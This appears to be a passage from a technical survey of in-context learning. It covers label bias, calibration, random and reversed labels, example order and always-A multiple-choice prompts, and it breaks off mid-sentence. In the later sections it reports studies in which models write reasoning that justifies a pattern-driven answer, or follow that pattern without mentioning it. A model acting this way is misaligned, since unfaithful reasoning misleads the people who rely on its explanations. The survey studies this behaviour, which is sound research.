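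One of the diffusion models lost the information while writing its answer. The labels were "true" and "false". When the researchers read the model's probabilities after a single step, it picked the right label 65% to 94% of the time, depending on the number of examples. When it generated the answer over several steps, it wrote "true" 69% to 99% of the time.

A model may still know the intended task when calibration fails to correct its answers. Liu tested prompts in which all eight examples had the same label. On a dog-versus-cat task, these prompts still scored 40 points below balanced ones after contextual calibration. Judged by that result alone, the model had largely missed the task. But when Liu translated the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B into label predictions, they favoured the correct answer almost every time, and only the later layers favoured the wrong one. This would mean that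 the model knew the task and that something other than a constant shift hid this knowledge. The evidence is not conclusive, because Liu scored only items for which "dog" was the right answer, and middle layers with a fixed bias towards "dog" would have scored just as well.

Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) applied both corrections in *TriCalRAG*, a benchmark for finding faults in computer logs. Two open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B, had to classify five-line log extracts as anomalous or normal, and half of the extracts were anomalous. Without examples, Mistral-Small labelled at least 98.7% of the extracts anomalous on three of the four datasets, where its accuracy was 50% or barely above.

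To find out whether label bias was the reason, the researchers compared the models' raw label probabilities with corrected ones in 24 combinations of model, dataset and type of prompt. They called a combination degenerate if the model labelled fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the extracts anomalous:

| Type of prompt (8 combinations each) | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
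|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Two fixed examples | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Three similar past incidents, with labels | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total degenerate | 11 | 10 | 12 |

Similar past incidents removed the problem, but the corrections did not. Patel and colleagues take this as evidence that the incidents do more than cancel a fixed preference for one label. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the models had missed the task, because the count measures how balanced the answers are, not whether they are correct. The result for batch calibration is also strange, since subtracting the average score can leave more than 85% of the answers on one side only if the scores are very skewed, with most extracts bunched together and a few far away. The past incidents could also have helped simply by letting the model copy the label of a close match.

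### Examples with the wrong labels

Another approach is to randomize the examples' labels and see what the model can still do. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave each of 16 examples a random label, so a rave review might be labeled Negative. They tested six language models, each with two ways of scoring answers, on 26 datasets. Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

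Other changes to the examples hurt performance more. When random English words replaced the real labels, models that predicted the label from the text lost 5 to 16 points. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing which labels are possible, what the texts look like and how the prompt is laid out. The link between text and label comes from the model's training.

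There are two reasons to be cautious about the random-label results. First, several of the models barely beat guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, so their accuracy could not fall much. Second, random labels don't favour any one label on average, so these experiments test whether a model needs true labels but provide little evidence about what happens when most of the labels are the same.

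Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separated two abilities in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the look of the texts and labels, and then applying what training has already taught the model. Task learning means picking up a new link between texts and labels from the examples themselves. A model that relies on recognition alone gives the same answer however the experimenter pairs the example texts with the labels:

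$$P(y\mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = P(y\mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}).$$

The researchers compared three kinds of prompt on 16 datasets. Correct labels let the model both recognize the task and learn which inputs go with which labels, while random labels let it only recognize the task. In the third kind, arbitrary symbols such as numbers replace the labels and nothing else in the prompt names the task, so the model has to learn the link between inputs and symbols. The numbers had built-in associations too ("0" leaned towards negative), so the researchers reassigned them at random for every test question.

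With random labels, accuracy stayed about the same regardless of model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 in the study, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above chance. With arbitrary symbols, small models gained little from extra examples, while large ones improved steadily. With 16 or more examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT-66B did as well with symbols as with the ordinary labels. Improvement was slower on the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Pan and colleagues concede that even learning from symbols might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches the pattern to something in its training data.

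Because of this distinction, successful calibration shows that a model can do the intended task, but not whether the examples taught it. When a better cut-off raises a model's accuracy on film reviews to 94%, the model can tell positive reviews from negative ones, but it may have been able to do so before it read any examples. On DBPedia, one example can't teach a model 14 topics. It can only show what sort of answer the prompt calls for, so the gain must come largely from the model recognizing the task.

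### What later work has changed

Pan and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between correct and random labels widens as models grow, so the claim that true labels hardly matter holds best for small models with few examples. Liu found large drops in accuracy in small models as well. On a task with four animal labels, three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters got 78% to 92% right with balanced, correct labels, 45% to 73% with random ones and 0% when all eight examples had the same wrong label.

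Liu also replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words. The models then put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog", the correct answer. They seemed to treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of permitted answers. This partly supports Min and colleagues, who argued that examples show which labels are possible. But it also shows that a model's usual knowledge of a task doesn't appear in its answers when the right word is missing from that list.

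Reversed labels are a stricter test than random ones because the examples consistently follow a rule that contradicts the familiar one. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) compares correct labels with systematically swapped ones, such as Positive for every bad review, and concludes that small models cannot adopt the swap. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that, on tasks that depend on understanding a given text, all the models it tested improved with reversed examples, including some with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters. The two findings may be compatible, since a model can improve without fully adopting the reversed rule.

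Task recognition and task learning also seem to be partly separate inside the model. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during training, and that models did worse at in-context learning when the competition was stronger. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) links the two abilities to different attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another, and uses reversed labels to check that they work independently.

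All of these experiments evaluate a model by the label it gives. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) examines which components of a task's definition a model can recover from the examples, because a model might predict the right labels with only part of the definition.

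## Why does accuracy change when the same examples are reordered?

Reordering the examples in a prompt can change accuracy greatly, even though the number of examples with each label stays the same. Zhao and colleagues gave the smallest GPT-3 two film reviews, one labelled Negative that called a film "fairly lame" and one labelled Positive that recommended an independent film. The model classified 88.5% of new reviews correctly when the negative review came first, but only 51.3% when the positive review did, about what it would score by giving every review the same label. With four examples, its accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending only on their order.

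Recency bias alone can't explain the two-review case. In the earlier model, the examples' pulls add up. If the last example pulls harder than the first by an amount $d$, the total is $b + d$ when the positive review comes last and $b - d$ when the negative one does, where $b$ is the built-in bias. If $b$ is zero, the two orders bias the answers equally in opposite directions, so accuracy should fall by about the same amount in both. A built-in preference for Negative would make the two orders differ. If $b = -d$, the totals are $0$ and $-2d$, so the model gives balanced answers when the positive review comes last and mostly answers Negative when the negative one does. The two accuracies fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because they don't show which label the model overused.

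### All 24 orders of four reviews

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021), Lu, Bartolo and colleagues drew four film reviews at random, two positive and two negative, and tested all 24 possible orders on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%, no better than guessing, so a bad result doesn't mean that the examples were bad. At best, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters passed 90%, close to supervised models trained on more than 60,000 reviews.

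Reordering the examples had little effect on the largest GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews, which averaged 93.9% over the orders tested and 94.7% over the best four. The effect was larger on Subj, a task that involves classifying sentences as subjective or objective, where accuracy averaged 71.2% over the orders tested and 81.1% over the best four. Giving the GPT-2 models more examples raised their accuracy, but the variation between orders stayed high and sometimes grew.

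A good order for one model was often a bad one for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the version half its size. Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for each model and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between the GPT-3 models with 2.7 and 175 billion parameters was 0.05.

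They then ignored which review was which and looked only at the label patterns. Two positive (P) and two negative (N) reviews can form six patterns: NNPP, NPNP, NPPN, PNNP, PNPN and PPNN. The rankings of these patterns also differed between models, and no pattern worked well for all of them.

### How much of this is recency bias?

Two models with exactly the same recency bias can have opposite accuracy rankings for the same label patterns. A ranking shows how much each pattern hurts accuracy, but not which label it favours. These results are therefore compatible with every model favouring the last labels it reads, even though the same patterns don't do badly in all of them.

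To see how, let the four positions pull with strengths 1, 2, 3 and 4, and give one model a built-in bias of +4 (towards Positive) and another a bias of −4 (towards Negative). The closer the total is to zero, the more balanced the answers:

| Label pattern | Pull from the examples | Total, built-in bias +4 | Total, built-in bias −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPNN | −4 | 0 | −8 |
| PNPN | −2 | +2 | −6 |
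| PNNP | 0 | +4 | −4 |
| NPPN | 0 | +4 | −4 |
| NPNP | +2 | +6 | −2 |
| NNPP | +4 | +8 | 0 |

PPNN is the best pattern for the model that leans Positive and the worst for the one that leans Negative. The two models' rankings of the patterns have a correlation of −1, although both models give later labels more weight in exactly the same way. Among models with different built-in biases, the correlations could take almost any value.

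Another reason the 0.05 correlation is weak evidence is that the largest GPT-3 did so well on film reviews that its accuracy hardly varied with order. With 256 test reviews, each one changes accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, so a few borderline cases could rearrange the model's whole ranking of the orders. The comparison of label patterns is also weak, since six patterns are too few for a reliable correlation. The drop from 88.7% to 51.6% between the two GPT-2 models is far too large to be noise, but different built-in biases might explain it.

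Lu and colleagues also found that most of the failing orders produced very lopsided predictions, as would happen if order mainly shifted the model towards one label. Contextual calibration raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 considerably, but the results still varied a lot between orders. The dummy input may have given a poor estimate of the shift after some orders, or the order may also have changed how well the model could tell good reviews from bad ones, which this kind of correction can't fix. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

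A test of recency bias has to track which answers the model gives, or at least control the position of examples that have the same answer as the new question. *SMMILE* (2025), a benchmark of medical questions with images, controlled the position. It used 69 problems with at least one such example, and compared results when one was at the beginning, at the end or elsewhere. It found a recency bias in favour of examples at the end. However, an example with the same answer may also resemble the question in other ways, so the models could have been using the most recent content and not just repeating the most recent label.

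### Choosing an order without labelled questions

An experimenter with plenty of labelled questions could simply test many orders and keep the best. Few-shot prompting is most useful when there are no such questions, so Lu and colleagues looked for a score that doesn't need them. Since bad orders tend to give lopsided answers, they searched for orders that give balanced ones:

1. Put the examples in every possible order, and after each one let the model write a new review of its own.
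2. Pool these invented reviews and discard the labels the model wrote for them.
3. After each order, have the model label every review in the pool.
4. Keep the four orders with the most even mix of labels.

The measure of evenness is entropy, and they call the score global entropy, or GlobalE. If $p_c(v)$ is the share of invented reviews that get label $v$ after order $c$, then

$$\text{GlobalE}(c) = -\sum_{v \in L} p_c(v)\log p_c(v).$$

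Here are some made-up results for a pool of ten reviews:

| Order | Labelled Positive | Labelled Negative | GlobalE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPNN | 1 | 9 | 0.33 |
| PNNP | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| NNPP | 10 | 0 | 0 |

An even split would score 0.69, the maximum for two labels, so PNNP ranks best of the three. The score doesn't measure whether the labels are right, so a model that labelled the reviews by tossing a coin would score close to 0.69. The method also assumes that the invented reviews are fairly balanced, much as batch calibration does for real questions.

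Even so, it worked well on the models of the time. Across eleven tasks, the chosen orders were on average 13% more accurate than the average order. That is a relative gain, so an accuracy of 60% would become about 68%. A second score, which measures how unsure the model is about each invented review, gained 9.6%. The table compares GlobalE's choices with the average order and with the best four orders, which the researchers could identify only by using the correct answers:

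| Task and model | Average order | Chosen by GlobalE | Best four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 1.5B | 66.8% | 81.8% | 86.1% |
| Film reviews, GPT-3 2.7B | 78.0% | 80.2% | 89.8% |
| Film reviews, GPT-3 175B | 93.9% | 93.9% | 94.7% |
| Subj, GPT-2 1.5B | 59.7% | 70.9% | 79.9% |
| Subj, GPT-3 2.7B | 49.1% | 54.3% | 60.3% |
| Subj, GPT-3 175B | 71.2% | 76.3% | 81.1% |

The gains vary widely. The small GPT-3 recovered less than a fifth of the possible improvement on film reviews, and on two other tasks the largest GPT-3 did slightly worse with GlobalE than with an average order.

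GlobalE has done less well on newer models. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, compared several ways of choosing an order on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using five classification tasks and 4 to 32 examples. GlobalE gained about one point over the original order on the Llama model and nothing on the Qwen model. This may not be a fair test, because the paper describes GlobalE as favouring orders that leave the model consistently confident, whereas Lu and colleagues' score favours a balanced mix of answers, regardless of confidence.

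Batorski and Swoboda's own method uses labelled questions. It gives each example $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and builds an order one place at a time, choosing among the remaining examples $R$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ comes next}) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_{j \in R} e^{\theta_j}}.$$

At first all the scores are equal, so every order is equally likely. The program draws a batch of orders, tests them, and adjusts the scores so that orders like the best fifth become more likely. After several rounds, it draws a final batch and keeps the order that does best on a separate set of questions. With 16 examples, the results on new questions were:

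| Task and model | Original order | Best of many random orders | Learned order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| Film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B | 92.1% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Subj, Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 79.7% | 85.2% |
| Subj, Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 90.1% | 93.2% |

Example order still affected accuracy a lot on Subj but hardly at all on film reviews. Lu and colleagues found the same contrast in the largest GPT-3 five years earlier. A researcher who tested only film reviews might conclude that newer models were no longer sensitive to order.

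*Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that scores based on the mix of labels also need a fixed list of possible answers, so they are undefined when the model has to write a summary or solve an open-ended maths problem. The paper describes a method called Batch-ICL, which avoids choosing an order by giving the model each example in a separate prompt and combining their effects on the answer. However, the model then never reads the examples together.

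### Reordering compared with replacing the examples

People who write few-shot prompts usually spend more effort choosing the examples than ordering them. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether that is justified, using 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano on topic classification, general knowledge and maths. For each model and dataset, they measured accuracy with ten sets of examples in ten orders each, for a total of 100 measurements.

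Let $a_{i,j}$ be the accuracy with set $i$ in order $j$. The researchers took the standard deviation along each row of the grid, where the examples stay the same and the order changes, and averaged over the ten rows:

$$\text{order sensitivity} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\operatorname{std}(a_{i,1}, \dots, a_{i,10}).$$

Doing the same along the columns gives the sensitivity to the choice of examples. Averaged over all models and datasets, reordering gave a standard deviation of 1.97 points and replacing the examples gave 2.25. The results for some of the models, in percentage points, were:

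| Model | Reordering | Replacing the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.23 | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.19 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 1B | 1.84 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2.34 | 1.98 |

The 1.97 is a standard deviation, while the 2021 figures are ranges from the worst order to the best, so comparing them doesn't show that the effect of order has shrunk from 35 points to 2. A range is always larger than a standard deviation. For values that follow a bell curve, it is on average about three times as large with ten values and nearly four times as large with 24. A standard deviation of 1.97 points would therefore correspond to a range of about 8 points over 24 orders. The older ranges also come from striking individual cases, while Li and colleagues averaged over 15 models and seven datasets and used 8 to 28 examples per prompt instead of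 four.

A fairer comparison still suggests that order effects have declined on average. Lu and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 10.7 points for the small GPT-3 on film reviews, although this figure also reflects differences between sets of examples. Some effects are still large despite the lower average. Llama 3 8B had a standard deviation of 8.8 points across orders on DBPedia topics, but only about 1 point on four of the other datasets.

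The similarity of 1.97 and 2.25 is harder to interpret than it looks. Here is an invented grid with two sets and two orders:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 84% | 80% |
| Set 2 | 80% | 84% |

Reordering either set changes accuracy by 4 points, and so does replacing one set with the other in either order. But both sets average 82%, as do both orders, so accuracy depends only on which set is paired with which order. A grid like this one could produce two similar standard deviations, in which case it makes little sense to ask whether the examples or their order matter more. Comparing each set's average accuracy over many orders would better isolate the effect of the examples.

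Good example orders didn't carry over between tasks. When Li and colleagues used the best order for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, on the harder MATH problems, nine models averaged 14.5% accuracy, compared with 14.8% for an average order and 18.8% for the best MATH order. This isn't surprising, because both tasks have open-ended answers, so an order could only mean something like "put the fifth example in alphabetical order first", and the fifth example in one set is unrelated to the fifth in the other.

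The paper is careless about earlier work. Its reference list credits Lu and colleagues' paper to a different group, and it says Zhao and colleagues blamed the early examples in the prompt, when they blamed the late ones. It also calls GPT-5-nano the model most sensitive to order, although three models in its own results were more sensitive. These errors don't change the measurements, but they are a reason to look for support in other studies.

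In other recent studies, order sometimes mattered and sometimes made little difference. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, mixed examples of two simple tasks, such as replacing words with their opposites and swapping them, with examples that combined both. The accuracy of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B varied widely depending on whether the combined examples came first, in the middle or last. In *D.Va* (2025), which presents a method for selecting examples, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored between 68.7% and 69.3% across three orderings. Three orderings are too few to find the best and worst cases, but careful selection may also have reduced the effect of order. Lu and colleagues mention an earlier study of GPT-3 in which order had little effect once the examples were chosen to resemble the question.

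### Tests on larger models and longer examples

Several researchers, including Bertsch and colleagues, had found that order matters less as prompts grow to hundreds of examples. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that this holds for classification but not for reasoning. They put the same examples in five random orders and measured the standard deviation of accuracy. As they added examples, the standard deviation fell on classification tasks but rose on maths and detective-story problems, where each example included a worked solution.

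They suggest that the model learns from worked solutions as a student learns from a textbook, and that abrupt changes of topic get in the way. To test this, they used a separate model to turn each example into a point in space, so that an order becomes a path through the points. They then built two paths from the same examples. Both kept similar examples close together, but one turned as gently as possible and the other as sharply as possible. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better with the gentle path at every length:

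| Number of examples | Geometry, gentle path | Geometry, sharp path | Number theory, gentle path | Number theory, sharp path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80.4% | 72.7% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 73.9% | 91.5% | 89.6% |
| 64 | 76.8% | 76.3% | 88.7% | 86.5% |
| 128 | 75.1% | 74.5% | 91.3% | 88.2% |

The difference of almost 8 points with 16 geometry examples shows that order can affect a much stronger model than those of 2021. A tendency to repeat labels can't easily explain this difference, since these problems have no short list of answers to repeat. But the difference on geometry nearly disappeared with 64 examples, which doesn't fit the claim that order matters more in longer prompts. The two paths are extreme cases, so they may behave differently from random orders.

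A related experiment covers more of the recent models, though it doesn't use few-shot prompts. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, gave 15 models up to 2,000 unlabelled items, such as film reviews, and asked which of two labels applied to most of them. In the main test the split was 55 to 45. The right answer is the same in any order, so here a change in the answer has to be an error. (Whether order should matter in a few-shot prompt is less obvious.)

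Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 points between the best and worst of its seven arrangements, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gap, at 40. These gaps are rough estimates because most arrangements had only about 30 test questions, and picking the best and worst of seven exaggerates the difference.

The models generally did best when the items with the majority label came first, and often worst when they were in the middle, whereas recency bias would favour items at the end. Chen and colleagues read 222 reasoning texts that led to wrong answers, and 72% of them mainly discussed items from the beginning of the list, usually stopping within the first 200. This suggests that the models make little use of items after the first few hundred, so they would favour early items even if they give the last label more weight in a short few-shot prompt.

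## What happens when option A is correct in every example?

An experimenter can make the labels in a multiple-choice prompt completely lopsided without making any of the examples false. All it takes is a different order of options:

```
Original example              In an always-A prompt

Which ocean is largest?       Which ocean is largest?
(A) Atlantic  (B) Indian      (A) Pacific   (B) Indian
(C) Pacific   (D) Arctic      (C) Atlantic  (D) Arctic
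Answer: (C)                   Answer: (A)
```

The Pacific is the right answer in both versions. The experimenter reorders every example like this and then asks a new question whose correct answer is not (A). If the examples include written reasoning, the experimenter must edit that too, so that any solution that goes through the options one by one follows their new order.

A model that follows the pattern gets the new question wrong, so its accuracy should be lower than after a prompt whose correct answers are spread over the letters:

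$$\text{drop} = \text{acc}_{\text{mixed}} - \text{acc}_{\text{always-A}}.$$

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) left out test questions whose correct answer was (A), because following the pattern in the examples would have helped the model answer them correctly.

The comparison with a mixed prompt matters because some models choose A whatever the examples show. In *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024), 11 of 13 open models kept answering A when the researchers shuffled the options. Such a model gets all of these test questions wrong after either prompt, so its accuracy doesn't drop. A small drop can therefore mean either that the pattern had little effect on the model or that the model already favoured A, and its accuracy after the mixed prompt shows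 which.

### Claude and GPT-3.5

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested prompts in which the correct answer to every example was (A). Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) write in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* that the models in that test produced step-by-step arguments for (A) on the new question. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that the effect was a drop of 4.7 points for Claude 1.0, an early Anthropic model, when it reasoned before answering.

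Radhakrishnan and colleagues repeated the test with 14 examples on a model built from the same base as Claude 1.3. They compared four ways of answering, two of which split the question into subquestions. In a separate test, the user suggested a wrong answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| How the model answered | Always-A examples | User suggests a wrong answer |
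|---|---|---|
| Letter only | −7.1 | −16.6 |
| Chain of thought | −1.2 | −21.3 |
| Subquestions, all in one text | −2.8 | −29.1 |
| Subquestions, each answered separately | +2.1 | −9.2 |

The always-A examples had a clear effect only when the model answered without reasoning. The researchers attributed the 2.1-point gain to noise, and the 1.2-point drop is even smaller. The user's suggestion had a much larger effect on the same model.

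In this experiment, reasoning seems to have protected the model from the pattern, but that may not hold in general. Chua and colleagues mention that Turpin's team found settings in which reasoning led a model to a biased answer it would have avoided by answering directly. Radhakrishnan and colleagues caution against comparing their drop with the earlier one, since the model, questions and prompt layout all differed. Two of their four question sets had only two options per question, so leaving out the questions with answer (A) removed half of each of those two sets.

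Chua and colleagues, including Turpin, tried the always-A prompt on GPT-3.5-Turbo while assembling a suite of nine biases, but left it out because it affected the model too weakly to be useful. They don't report the size of the effect, so it is hard to compare with the result for Claude 1.0. The nine biases they kept raised the rate of biased answers by 14 to 67 points. An effect of 4.7 points, like the one on Claude 1.0, could easily have been too weak for their purposes, so the two results may not conflict.

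GPT-3.5-Turbo did pick up other irrelevant patterns. In one prompt, the researchers put a black square next to the correct option in every example and next to a wrong option in the new question. The model chose that wrong option 64.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% without the squares. Squares may have influenced GPT-3.5-Turbo more than letters did because a square looks like a mark the author put on the right answer, whereas every question has an option A. This wouldn't explain a difference between GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude. The models, questions and prompts could all have contributed to such a difference, and neither study varied them one at a time.

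### Questions made of random words

When the questions are real, a model can use its knowledge instead of following the pattern in the examples. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, prevented this with NonsenseQA, a test of 1,000 "questions" that each consist of 5 to 20 random words, with four options of one to six random words. They picked the "correct" option at random, with each letter correct equally often. The prompt contained five solved examples of the same kind and asked the model to think step by step. They tested 13 open models with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters.

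If the correct answers are scattered over the letters, no model can do better than 25% except by luck. The researchers then moved the correct option to the same position in all the examples and all the test questions, and did this for each position in turn. Here the test question follows the pattern too, so a high score means that the model used it. (In the tests on Claude and GPT-3.5, using the pattern lowered the score.)

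A fixed preference for certain letters can't explain a high average over the four positions. Suppose a model ignores the examples and picks A, B, C and D at rates $q_A$, $q_B$, $q_C$ and $q_D$. It scores $q_A$ when the correct option is always at A, $q_B$ when it is always at B, and so on. Since the rates add up to one, the average is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(q_A + q_B + q_C + q_D) = 25\%.$$

An average well above 25% must therefore come from the examples. Here are the results for seven of the models:

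| Model | Worst position | Best position | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.4% | 97.3% | 95.4% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 92.9% | 99.4% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.8% | 91.2% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.3% | 84.1% | 66.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34.4% | 84.7% | 56.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.4% | 62.4% | 44.4% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 30.1% | 49.5% | 40.3% |

All 13 models averaged at least 40%, so they all used the pattern to some extent. Larger models didn't always use it more. Gemma 3 27B scored lower than Gemma 3 12B, and Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 54.1%, well below Qwen3-14B.

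The accuracy gaps between positions suggest that built-in preferences still affected the results. The pattern was equally regular at every position, but Gemma 3 12B's accuracy was 50 points higher at its best position than at its worst. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, did almost equally well at every position.

The paper's detailed results appear to contain a labelling error. One column is labelled as accuracy for the original, scattered order of options, and it reaches 99.4% for Nemotron-Cascade-8B. That is impossible for randomly assigned answers, and the paper's text puts accuracy in the original order at around 25%. The table's averages are also correct only if they cover four runs, but the original order and the four positions would make five. The column most likely shows one of the four positions. If it is A, as the usual order suggests, eight of the 13 models did best when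 the answer was always A, while Gemma 3 12B did worst.

### Three kinds of model

Nowak and colleagues sort the models into three groups. "Explicit" models, such as GPT-OSS-20B, refer directly to the answers in the examples in their reasoning and use them to choose an answer. "Implicit" models, such as Qwen3-8B, score well above chance without mentioning the answers in the examples. Models in the third group, such as Gemma 3 27B, are "unable to exploit the bias".

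The group labels slightly oversimplify the results. They combine how much models use the pattern with whether they mention it, and a model could be high on one and low on the other. Gemma 3 27B averaged 44.4%, so it did exploit the pattern, but less often. The researchers also describe the implicit models as consistently scoring above 50%, but Qwen3-8B fell to 43.3% in its worst position.

Even so, the explicit group shows that using the pattern can be a deliberate step in a model's written reasoning, so a bias in the probability of the letter A may not be the whole explanation. Asking GPT-OSS-20B for step-by-step reasoning didn't stop it from using the pattern, and may have helped it do so.

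A score of 95% on NonsenseQA is evidence that a model can detect the pattern and apply it. The questions are strings of random words, so the model has no relevant knowledge to use instead, and no other rule in the examples would do better than guessing. The score therefore doesn't show that the model prefers the pattern to its own knowledge. The same model might ignore the pattern completely when asked about the largest ocean.

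### Letter, position or repeated answer?

When (A) is correct in every example, a model could repeat the answer it has just seen, choose whichever option carries the letter A, or choose the first option in the list. To separate these, Nowak and colleagues changed how the prompt marks the options and how the model answers. They replaced the letters in front of the options with identical dashes, had the model write out the full text of its chosen option, or did both:

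| Options marked with | Model answers with | What is the same in every example |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | A letter | The answer given, the correct option's letter and its position |
| Dashes | A letter | The answer given and the correct option's position |
| Letters | The option's text | The correct option's letter and its position |
| Dashes | The option's text | The correct option's position |

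When the options are marked with dashes but the answer is a letter, a model has to work out that the third option counts as C. Accuracy fell somewhat in this format, and some models came close to chance in certain positions, but Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B had high averages. Accuracy fell more when models had to answer with the full text of an option. Six of the 13 models then averaged close to chance, even with the letters still in front of the options.

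This suggests that much of the effect came from repeating an answer. When every example ends in "A", a model can write "A" again without considering the options, much as in majority-label and recency bias. It can't do this when the examples end in different words, because there is no common answer to copy. However, full-text answers also make the pattern harder to notice, since the model has to find each answer in its list of options and compare the positions. The researchers also changed the instructions, telling the models not to write option letters. The drop therefore doesn't measure the effect of copying alone.

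When options were marked with dashes and models answered in full text, position was the only cue that could help, and some models scored above chance with it. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 54.0% and stayed above 49% in every position. Nemotron-Cascade-8B averaged 49.0%, but its accuracy ranged from 28.6% to 65.5% across positions. Nowak and colleagues describe eight models as performing at chance in this format, but that count seems high, since only five averaged below 30%.

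Across the four formats, most models seem to have relied largely on the repeated letter, but GPT-OSS-20B could also use position alone.

### Real questions that follow the pattern

Nowak and colleagues also tested CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options. They moved the correct option to each position in turn, once in the test questions alone and once in the examples as well. The difference between the two shows how much the pattern in the examples added. These are averages over the five positions, with letters as labels and answers:

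| Model | Only test questions moved | Examples moved too |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 44.7% | 68.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.9% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.4% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.2% | 82.9% |

All 13 models did better when the examples shared the test questions' pattern, though most gained only a few points. DeepSeek's large gain should be read cautiously because its starting score is very low for such easy questions. Badly formatted answers may partly explain the low score, since the researchers noticed this problem with the DeepSeek models on another benchmark.

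The gains are smaller partly because a model that already gets 82% right can gain at most 18 points. But this limit doesn't fully explain the difference. Without the pattern, GPT-OSS-20B missed 26.1% of the questions, and the pattern raised its accuracy by 10.5 points, about 40% of the possible gain. The same model followed the pattern almost every time on random words, so it evidently relied on the pattern less when a question had meaning, even on many questions it would otherwise get wrong. It may have been confident in some of those wrong answers. With dashes and full-text answers, its gain on CommonsenseQA almost disappeared.

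These results don't show whether a model would follow the pattern over the correct answer, because here the two always matched. A test of this would need to keep the correct answer at one position in the examples and move it to a different position in the test questions, as in the tests on Claude. A model like GPT-OSS-20B would be a good candidate, since it is known to detect the pattern.

Examples can also hurt a model when nobody has deliberately built a pattern into them. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) gave three solved examples to MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, and its accuracy on exam questions fell from 47.6% to 35.7%. For each answer letter, they also took the gap between how often the model chose it and how often it was correct, then averaged the four gaps. The reported average rose from 0.137 to 0.472. An average of 0.472 would require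 the model to give nearly all its answers to letters that are correct less than 6% of the time. That is implausible for a four-option exam, so there may be an error in the calculation. The fall in accuracy doesn't depend on this measure, but it could have causes other than a preference for certain letters.

### Built-in preferences in recent models

A prompt in which every example's answer is A adds to whatever preference a model already has. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) measured built-in preferences in 41 versions of open models on 12 benchmarks. The models have between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and come from families such as Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 2. In the main test, the researchers took the most probable answer letter as the model's answer, with no written reasoning.

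They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once at every letter. If a model sticks with the same option throughout, its answers land once on every letter and can't make the overall count uneven. Only questions on which the model switches options can do that. If $F$ is the share of such questions, and $g$ is the distribution of letters the model picks on them, the unevenness of all its answers $f$ is

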